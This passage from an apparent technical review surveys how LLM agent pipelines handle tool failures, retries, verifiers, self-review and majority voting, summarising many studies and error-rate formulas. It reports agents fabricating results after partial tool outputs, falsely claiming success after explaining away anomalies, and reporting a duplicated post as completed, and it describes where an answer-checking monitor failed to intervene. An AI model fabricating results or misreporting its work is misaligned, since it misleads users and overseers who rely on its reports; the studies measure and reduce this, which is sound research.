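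It is unclear how much noticing a problem helped agents recover. Among trials with the same fault, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed a problem. Once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The overall recovery rates, 55.6% when agents noticed a problem and 55.7% when they didn't, are misleading because wrong values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the least harmful by this score.

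Newer models also miss silent failures. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. The catalogue's software made the same mistake on every call, such as ignoring a condition. Nothing in the reply revealed the mistake, so an agent could find it only by making further queries. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89% of these runs, GPT-5.6 Terra in 62% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 59%.

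Dip and colleagues then had a program make those queries. It checked, for example, that the tumour samples and the other samples added up to the total. If the catalogue ignores that condition, it counts all 400 records in both groups, and the sum is 800. A warning from this program cut wrong answers to 11% for Sol, but left them at 54% for Terra and 63% for Luna.

For seven open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, the warning lowered the rate of wrong answers only from 74% to 70%. It had a larger effect on their average stated confidence, which was 1.00 in clean runs and 0.43 after a warning. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18%. Without that option, the models had apparently treated a number as the only acceptable answer.

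Withholding the suspect count cut wrong answers to 1.7% for the open models and to 1.4% or less for each GPT-5.6 model, but it did not help the models complete the task. The open models' share of correct answers fell from 16% to 2%, and nearly all the other runs ended without a count.

Agents did much better when they could repair the call themselves. Dip and colleagues gave them documentation for nine public research databases with one filter name slightly wrong. The databases ignored the unknown filter and returned a count that was too high. On average, the three GPT-5.6 models reported wrong counts in 58% of runs without the researchers' checks and 9% with them. With the checks, 90% of their answers were correct. Most of the gain probably came from a program that rejected unknown filter names, since that check alone did as well as the full set for the open models. Like the schema check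 in the previous section, it turns a silent error into a visible one that the agent can fix.

An agent may also notice that something is wrong without knowing why. *LEAF*, a November 2026 study of agents that control robots, tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, among other models. It found that the strongest models could repair a failure once they knew its hidden cause, but their main difficulty was finding that cause. Agents also noticed small anomalies, explained them away and falsely claimed success. They had inspected the scene after last letting go of an object in only 14% of these false claims.

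### Finding another route

When a fault lasts, the agent needs a different tool or a different series of steps. Zhu, Ma and colleagues built ToolMaze to test this in *When Tools Fail* (2026). They gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 400 tasks, both without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault. A temporary fault affected only the first call to a tool, while a permanent one affected every call. Agents could recover by retrying, by switching to an equivalent tool, or by stopping if no other route existed. The table shows average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail.

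| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Quiet | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The results for loud faults fit Kraishan's, where losing a tool did far more harm than a timeout. Quiet faults look much more harmful in ToolMaze than in Kraishan's end states. ToolMaze tasks typically end in an action that depends on earlier results, such as emailing a converted price, so a wrong value is more likely to affect the score.

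The studies disagree about how much prompts help. On temporary quiet faults, the ToolMaze warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task success from 7% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%. Kraishan's instruction only asked for a check, whereas the ToolMaze prompt also described ways to recover. The wrong values in ToolMaze may also have been easier to spot, since Zhu and colleagues give a negative stock count as an example. Even with the warning, both models did far worse than they did without a fault, when Gemini completed 71% of tasks and Claude 77%.

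Larger models did not recover much better. Across the six open models in the study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point rise in success when there were no faults, but only a 4.9-point rise in recovery.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made other routes harder to find. Agents had to search a collection of 1,665 tools to complete 327 retail tasks, each of which took at least five tool calls. The researchers replaced some of the necessary tools with ones that returned an error, returned a wrong value or did a related but different job. They always left at least one route to the answer open.

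Without these replacements, GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks, and the best of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 77.1%. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that was the longest route.

In a separate comparison of the three replacements, all four models performed worst when tools returned wrong values. Agents used a wrong value in a later call in 42.2% of cases, but they never used an error message that way. Some of the wrong values should have been easy to reject, such as a refund status of "tuna".

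When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than five points. The agents had often already found a useful tool and failed to choose it. In failed runs with replaced tools, this was true before 71% of the calls that brought the agent no closer to the answer.

Later stages of a pipeline can handle some failures better than others. When tools were replaced, GPT-5.4 ended 81% of its failed runs by reporting that it couldn't provide the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash was still searching when 85% of its failed runs ended, and DeepSeek V4 Flash returned a wrong value in 66% of its. A later stage can respond to GPT-5.4's report, but it would probably accept DeepSeek's value as a real answer.

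Agents choose better after a tool fails when they can see which other tools are available. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this on difficult ToolMaze tasks where tools failed without reporting an error. They attached a warning to suspicious results that named the violated rule and listed tools that could do the same job. Four DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 models completed 28.1% of tasks with these warnings and 10.9% without them. In a separate test on the two DeepSeek models, a warning without the list brought no gain.

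Training can also teach an agent what to do after a failure. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models on more than 50,000 records of tool use, with recoveries written by GPT-5. During a task, the system also matched each error to the closest of at least 55 stored failures and supplied the recovery for it. Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate rose from 24% to 90%, compared with 33% after training on successful runs only. Without the stored failures, the trained model's recovery rate was 61%.

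These figures depend heavily on GPT-5, which also simulated the tools and graded the runs. The models may have partly learned the kind of recovery that GPT-5 rates highly. The method also has to detect an error before it can look up a response, so it helps less with values that are wrong but plausible.

### When a retry does harm

Retrying works well for temporary failures that produce an explicit error. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both far weaker than current models, on 20 short tasks. When the only faults were timeouts, 79 of 80 runs succeeded, compared with 75 of 80 when tools refused calls because there had been too many. The faults affected only about one call in six, so nearly half of these runs probably had none.

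Gupta also compared two agent designs. Agents that alternated reasoning with action recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that also wrote a review of their failures recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could be due to chance, but neither this experiment nor Kraishan's gives any evidence that more reflection improves recovery.

A program can also retry every call, whether or not the agent notices a fault. Dip and colleagues sent each call twice and used the second reply. On ToolMaze's temporary quiet faults, agents completed 60% of tasks with this method, compared with 48% when the program used the researchers' checks to choose which calls to retry. But the method did not correct the catalogue's recurring wrong counts, and it caused an average of 2.4 duplicate bookings, payments or messages per run.

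Repeated calls can also use up an agent's time. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials. Kraishan gives no matching figure for runs without a fault, so some of this repetition may be normal. The agents usually changed the arguments between calls, and made three or more identical calls in a row in less than 2% of trials.

Weaker models get stuck more easily. *SciAgentGym* (2026) reports that they escaped loops of failed calls on scientific tasks only 35.7% of the time. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a loop without an effective limit can run up costs, fill the agent's working history and repeat actions in the outside world. Woo and colleagues mention one such limit, in a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times.

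Even a single retry is risky if the original action may have gone through. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that a call that times out may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without its effect being visible yet. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5's call to publish a LinkedIn announcement timed out. The agent checked the recent posts before publishing again. The first post then went through late, leaving a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed.

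An idempotency key prevents such duplicates. It is a label that stays the same on every attempt, so the service can recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Without a key, a program can check whether the action has succeeded before it retries, but *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that this leaves a short window for duplicates. Claude sent its second post during that window.

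*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested four levels of protection against lost and delayed replies. The three simpler levels each allowed a repeated action in 33 of every 50 trials, and the most complete level allowed none. The study also found that preventing a duplicate does not show whether the original action succeeded. If the warehouse agent's request to sign a lease times out, an idempotency key stops it from signing a second lease, but the agent still has to find out whether it signed the first.

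## Verification steps

A verifier is a stage that judges another stage's output and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. After a timeout, the warehouse agent can verify whether it signed the lease by checking the landlord's records, or by asking a second model to read its notes and judge whether the signature went through. Checking the records adds new information, as does running a program's tests or rereading a database. A model that only reads the notes must rely on them and its training.

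A verifier's effect also depends on what happens after it rejects an output. In acceptance with redo, the pipeline discards the output, and the stage that wrote it starts again from the original task. In review with repair, that stage or the reviewer edits the rejected output.

### Trying again until the verifier accepts

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let s be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects, and a the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. On any attempt, the verifier accepts a wrong output with probability e(1 − s) and a correct one with probability (1 − e)(1 − a). If the author tries again after every rejection, and each attempt has the same independent chance of being wrong, the error rate among accepted outputs is

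e(1 − s)/[e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

With e = 0.2, s = 0.8 and a = 0.1, this is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.72), or 5.3%. The verifier accepts 76% of attempts, so the author needs about 1.3 attempts per task.

*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same result in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds of a correct answer by (1 − a)/(1 − s). Here that factor is 4.5, which raises the odds from 4:1 to 18:1. If s = a, the factor is 1 and the error rate doesn't change. For example, a verifier that rejects half of all outputs at random doubles the number of attempts without lowering the error rate.

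Redo also fails if the author keeps making the same mistake. Suppose it always gets the same fifth of the tasks wrong and the rest right. Each wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing the check on every attempt, so all of them eventually pass and the error rate is back at 20%. Limiting attempts helps. If the pipeline gives up after the second rejection, 8.3% of accepted answers are wrong and 13.6% of tasks end without an answer, which is at least a visible failure.

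That example assumes that the verifier judges each attempt independently, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent. False alarms can repeat too. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to check agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of the false alarms came from programs that rejected every output for their task, right or wrong, so retrying could not get an answer accepted.

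*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) reports an experiment in which retries did worse than the formula assumes. Two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, wrote programs, database queries and shell commands for 72 tasks. A few simple tests checked each first answer, and the model made one fresh attempt if they rejected it. The tests never rejected a correct answer. Ornith got 35 tasks wrong, of which the tests caught 18 and the new attempts solved 6. Gemma got 32 wrong, of which the tests caught 23 and the new attempts solved 5. The models had solved 51% and 56% of all tasks on their first try, so independent retries would have solved about 9 and 13, but tasks that a model has already failed once are harder for it than average.

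When the models instead repaired the rejected answer using the test's error message, Ornith solved 1 of its 18 and Gemma 6 of its 23. None of the differences between the methods was statistically significant. Neither method could correct the wrong first answers that passed the tests (17 for Ornith and 9 for Gemma), because the models tried again only after a rejection.

### Sending an output back for repair

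Repair adds two more rates. Let r be the chance that repair fixes a wrong output that the reviewer rejected, and b the chance that it spoils a correct output that the reviewer rejected. A wrong output stays wrong unless the reviewer catches it and the repair works. A correct output becomes wrong only if there is a false alarm and the repair does damage. The new error rate is therefore

e′ = e(1 − sr) + (1 − e)ab

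With s = 0.8, r = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the same reviewer lowers an error rate of 20% to 12.8% but raises an error rate of 2% to 4.0%. It absorbs errors in the first case because there are many to fix, and amplifies them in the second because 98% of its inputs are already correct and can only get worse. Fixes and new errors balance when the incoming error rate is e = ab/(sr + ab), or 5.9% with these numbers.

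The two-state model of right and wrong content also applies here, with c = sr and f = ab. If the rates don't change, repeating the review moves the error rate towards 5.9%, whether it starts above or below that level. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses the condition for review to reduce errors as a ratio. When 75% of outputs are initially correct, the share of errors review corrects must be more than three times the share of correct outputs it spoils. When 95% are initially correct, it must be more than 19 times.

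*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports enough data to calculate all four rates. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution with a written critique, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (s) | Of these, fixed (r) | Correct answers rejected (a) | Of these, spoiled (b) | Wrong answers before and after |
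|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 9 of 41 | 18 of 52 | 3 of 18 | 48, then 42 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 12 of 27 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 1 | 48, then 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 52 | None rejected | 48, then 48 |

Gemini caught the most errors when it reviewed itself, but it also raised 18 false alarms. These did little harm only because Gemini gave the same answer again in 15 of the 18 cases. It changed the other three answers, and all three became wrong. At these rates, self-review would harm any author that is wrong less than about 24% of the time. The study is small, and the six-point gain from self-review could be due to chance.

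The better choice of reviewer depends on what happens after a rejection. Gemini accepted 41 of its own answers, of which 7 were wrong (17%), while gpt-oss-20b accepted 72, of which 21 were wrong (29%). If each rejection led to an independent fresh attempt instead of a repair, self-review would leave fewer errors but need about 2.4 attempts per task instead of 1.4. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, though, since a model that fails an olympiad problem once is likely to fail it again.

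### Models reviewing their own answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, the best-known study of self-correction, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without outside information. After one round, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. When the researchers used the true answers to stop the models from revising correct work, the scores rose to 97.5% and 89.7%. That procedure has no false alarms, so a is 0. On multiple-choice questions, it also rules out an option, which makes the next guess easier.

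The published averages don't show how many answers GPT-4's review fixed and how many it spoiled. Of GPT-4's 200 first answers, 9 were wrong, and the review left it with 8 fewer correct answers overall. Reitich calculates that the review must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct answers and fixed between 0 and 9 wrong ones.

Those models are now obsolete, and later results are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models on up to three tasks each. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task combinations, including 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions and 10 of 28 on school mathematics.

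Two of these combinations show how much the initial error rate matters. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its correct ones to wrong ones. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers, and it changed only 5% of its correct ones to wrong ones. But only 17% of the smaller model's first answers were right, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, while the larger model started at 89% and lost 1.1 points.

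Some of the smaller model's gain may not come from correcting errors. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that apparent self-correction in small and mid-sized models often comes from a change in the answer's format that lets the scoring program read it.

The correction rate can also fall as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper suggests that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix. If so, self-review becomes less useful as a model improves, because the model makes fewer errors and each is harder to correct.

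Models sometimes miss mistakes that they know how to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same mistakes in their own output and in text from someone else. On average, they missed 64.5% of the mistakes in their own output that they could correct in the other text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced this rate by 89% on average, so the models had often been able to correct the mistake but had not started to check.

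Many reasoning models now show signs of checking their own work unprompted. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found such signs in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check added almost nothing for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, probably because they had already checked their work while answering.

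### When the reviewer shares the author's errors

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models as both writers and verifiers of solutions. Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Similarity therefore lowers s, and a catch rate measured on one model's mistakes may overestimate the rate for another's.

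Models from different developers share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a finding that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Adding reviewers therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In one test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

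A judge may accept its own wrong answer because it is biased towards itself or because the question is hard. To separate the two, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares a judge's verdict on its own wrong answer with its verdict on a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the extra leniency towards its own answer as self-preference. Replacing the judge with an equally capable model removes self-preference but may not help with hard questions.

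The same reviewer can improve one model's code and make another's worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming problems and reviewed the solutions without running any code. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong programs and broke 6 of its 83 correct ones. But it fixed only 3 of Claude's 10 wrong programs and broke 13 of the 106 correct ones.

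Claude's lower error rate explains only part of the difference. If GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken Claude's programs at the same rates as its own, it would have fixed about 6 and broken about 8, for a net loss of one or two instead of ten. So its rates were also worse on Claude's programs, perhaps because a stronger author's errors are harder to find.

Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that were correct from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude working alone had reached 91.4%. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026), only 9 of 96 author-reviewer pairings of 12 open models beat the stronger model working alone. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's review raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B would have scored 6.4 points higher by answering alone.

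Reviewers tended to follow the answer they were given. When the author was wrong but the reviewer had answered correctly on its own, the reviewed answer was correct only 40% of the time with a stronger reviewer and 17% with a weaker one. A second model that answers before it sees the first answer avoids this influence.

### Checks that run code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received 20 programming requests in a row and built each one on its code from the previous requests. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agents didn't see the results. The agents completed 95% of individual requests and 51% of the 20-request chains. The compounding formula gives 36% for 20 steps at 95%, close to the 39% of chains that never had an error. The other completed chains had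 errors that the agents later repaired.

The same ten models were poor reviewers. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of them 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones to accept or reject. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, while the three strictest rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The difference s − a was at most 0.15, and at zero, redoing rejected work gains nothing. The test was hard because all of this code had already been submitted as finished, so the errors that its writers could easily find were gone.

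Telling agents the result of the hidden tests helped more. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one repair, which raised the average share of chains completed from 51% to 59%. Requests built on broken code failed about twice as often as others, but requests built on successfully repaired code failed no more often than those built on code that had passed from the start.

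More information about the failure raised r. When GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 were told only that each attempt had been rejected, they had repaired 30% of failed requests after one round and 54% to 59% after eight. Telling them once which tests had failed led to about as many repairs as three rounds of plain rejection.

False alarms did little damage. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at random that correct work had failed, about 98% of the needless repairs left the work correct, so b was about 0.02. But repairs to work that was wrong sometimes broke something else. Across the ten agents, the extra repair rounds raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke. The repair formula leaves out this kind of damage because it treats each output as either right or wrong.

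The hidden tests came from each project's human developers. Tests that the agents wrote themselves barely lowered the chance of submitting wrong code, probably because an agent that misunderstands a request writes tests with the same misunderstanding. *ExeCRE* (2026) reports that model-written tests can also reject correct programs and lead to needless changes.

Simple rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, the opposite mistake from lenient model reviewers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes one that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. Most such false rejections come from formatting and notation. With redo, a checker like this leads to extra attempts but lets no errors through, whereas with repair, correct answers that it rejects may be made wrong.

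### Invented results after a tool fails

A check against the world can also compare an agent's answer with what its tools returned. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, using agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on half of all retries, while the other faults persisted. Every task had another route to the answer.

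Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one. It counted an answer as an honest failure if the agent reported the problem or gave no result, and as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, even if the agent seemed to have calculated it honestly from bad data. In one such case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum of $32,000 as the total revenue, which was really $48,750.

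| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
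| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Agents fabricated answers most often when a tool gave them a plausible fragment. To check that the content of the reply was responsible, the researchers replaced the same tool reply with a partial result, an empty one or a refusal. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with a partial result, 19.8% with an empty one and 16.0% with a refusal. The paper gives no fabrication rate for runs without a fault, so something other than the fault may have caused some of these answers.

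The models also differed in how often they fabricated. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 5.5% of runs with faults, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Yet Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek, in 62.9% of runs compared with 67.6%.

Kaynar and colleagues call the cause silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and builds on it. After a partial or malformed result, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, so fabrication was not mainly a last resort after many failed attempts.

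The researchers then added a monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error had appeared, it reviewed each step and could send the agent advice. Before the agent submitted its answer, the monitor ran four checks:

1. A program looked for the answer's main values in the tool outputs, and objected if none of them appeared there.
2. If the answer contained no checkable value, the agent had to restate it.
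3. For sums, averages and counts, a program recalculated the result from the retrieved rows. This ran before any objection from the first check, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. The model checked whether the answer addressed the original question.

After an objection, the agent could revise its answer once. An earlier version of the check only prompted the model to say whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

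| Set-up | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated after a partial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| Monitor without the fourth check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Instruction never to fabricate, no monitor | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| No written reasoning, no monitor | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |

The monitor reduced fabrication for all four agents, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The check that recalculated totals caused some of the false alarms because it mishandled tasks that needed a further step, such as converting a total.

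The instruction never to fabricate helped mainly when the tool reported an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also found that an explicit failure signal mattered most. The paper's prompt cut dishonest answers about tenfold, but the tools in its tests returned nothing usable. An agent that gets a partial result may not know that anything is missing.

The monitor had the same weakness. In 224 of 324 runs with a partial-result fault, it never intervened because no error had appeared. Its final checks could not have caught the $32,000 total either, since that figure is the correct sum of the rows the tool returned. Catching it requires information from outside the tool's reply, such as the number of rows in the full table.

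## Voting and redundant attempts

A pipeline can collect several answers instead of checking one. The answers can come from different models or from repeated attempts by one model, and the pipeline keeps the most common. Voting absorbs an error when enough of the other answers are correct, but fails when they contain the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose three voters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

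0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Accuracy therefore rises from 80% to 89.6% with three voters. With five, adding up the chances of three, four and five correct votes gives 94.2%, and accuracy approaches 100% as more voters are added. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters lowers accuracy. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%.

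When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and the rest are split evenly among six wrong ones, the right answer almost always wins when there are many attempts. But if 45% of attempts give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, adding attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

How much to trust a particular result depends on the winner's lead. If d is the lead in votes and every voter is independently right with probability p, the majority on a yes-or-no question is right with probability

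1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but an 8 to 6 majority is right only 84.5% of the time, the same as a 2 to 0 vote would be.

### When voters fail together

Now suppose that each voter is still wrong 20% of the time, but on 10% of inputs all of them fail together, perhaps because they all read the same faulty sales figure. On the other 90%, their errors are independent and each voter is wrong with probability x. Since the total has to be 20%,

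0.10 + 0.90x = 0.20, so x = 1/9, or about 11.1%

On those other inputs, three voters produce a wrong majority with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³, or 3.43%. For five voters the figure is 1.15%. The total error rates are

- three voters: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0343 = 13.1%
- five voters: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0115 = 11.0%

No number of voters can bring the rate below 10%.

*Odds Law* proves a general version of this limit. As a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of inputs on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Errors can be correlated even when there are no such inputs, for example when each voter is right 95% of the time on an easy half of the inputs and 65% on a hard half. The table compares the error rates of panels whose voters are each wrong 20% of the time on average.

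| Voters | Independent errors | All fail together on 10% of inputs | Half the inputs are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| Very many | 0% | 10% | 0% |

With three or five voters, the panel whose voters are less accurate on half the inputs does worse than the panel whose voters sometimes fail together, but adding voters would fix only the first. A trial with a small panel therefore can't show whether adding voters would keep improving the results.

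Difficulty can also vary smoothly, as in the model from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). By its formula, if voters are each wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between their underlying scores is 0.1, the panel's error rate can't fall below 0.4%, however many voters it has. If the correlation is 0.5, the error rate can't fall below 11.7%.

Requiring a unanimous vote is a poor defence against shared errors. With three independent voters, only 1.5% of unanimous answers are wrong. In the example where all voters fail together on 10% of inputs, 13.8% of unanimous answers are wrong, slightly more than the 13.1% for a simple majority, because requiring unanimity rejects many correct answers but none of the shared errors. Anyone choosing how many votes to require therefore has to estimate the shared errors first. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds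 in committees of AI agents* (2026) does this using votes from 28 language models on four tasks.

### Voting with unreliable parts

So far, the vote count itself has been perfect. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, asked whether a machine could be reliable if every part could fail, including the parts that correct errors. His basic part takes three inputs and outputs whatever the majority of them carry, but gives the opposite output with probability ε. If each input is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

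η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two inputs are wrong. With ε = 8%, one round of voting reduces an error rate of 20% to 16.7%, and further rounds bring it down to about 10.7%, where it stays. If ε is one sixth or more, repeated voting drives the error rate towards 50%, where the output is no better than a coin toss.

A useful machine must also compute something between votes. The parts that do this combine different inputs, and one wrong input can spoil the result, so errors build up before the next vote can remove them. Von Neumann's proof for a whole circuit therefore requires parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. His construction also roughly triples the number of parts for each extra layer of the circuit, which he called impractical.

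Von Neumann's alternative was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires and alternate parts that compute with parts that restore agreement within the bundle, much like regenerative repeaters on a long communication line. This design tolerates failure rates up to about 1.07%. At a failure rate of 0.5%, an operation goes wrong about 3% of the time on bundles of 1,000 wires and about three times in 10 billion on bundles of 10,000. The exact thresholds depend on the design, and all of them assume independent failures. Von Neumann had the wires shuffled between votes so that copies of the same error would not enter the same vote.

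He also pointed out that a machine with a single output wire can't be more reliable than the part that drives it. In an agent pipeline, that part is the step that combines several answers into one. A program that counts identical answers will hardly ever fail, but a language model that reads five reports and decides which agree has its own ε.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. Software engineers hoped that the teams' errors would be independent. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the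 experiment, which consisted of a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on each of two tests.

Several programmers had made the same geometry mistakes without copying each other, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared failures, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts. They did not conclude that it never works.

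In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. On 429 of a million tests, at least two of these programs failed, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

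Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for majorities of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two sound programs always outvote it. Voting almost eliminated individual mistakes, and the remaining failures look like one shared mistake. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests, 31% of all possible trios would contain at least two of them, and the average trio would fail 131 times, as Ron and colleagues found.

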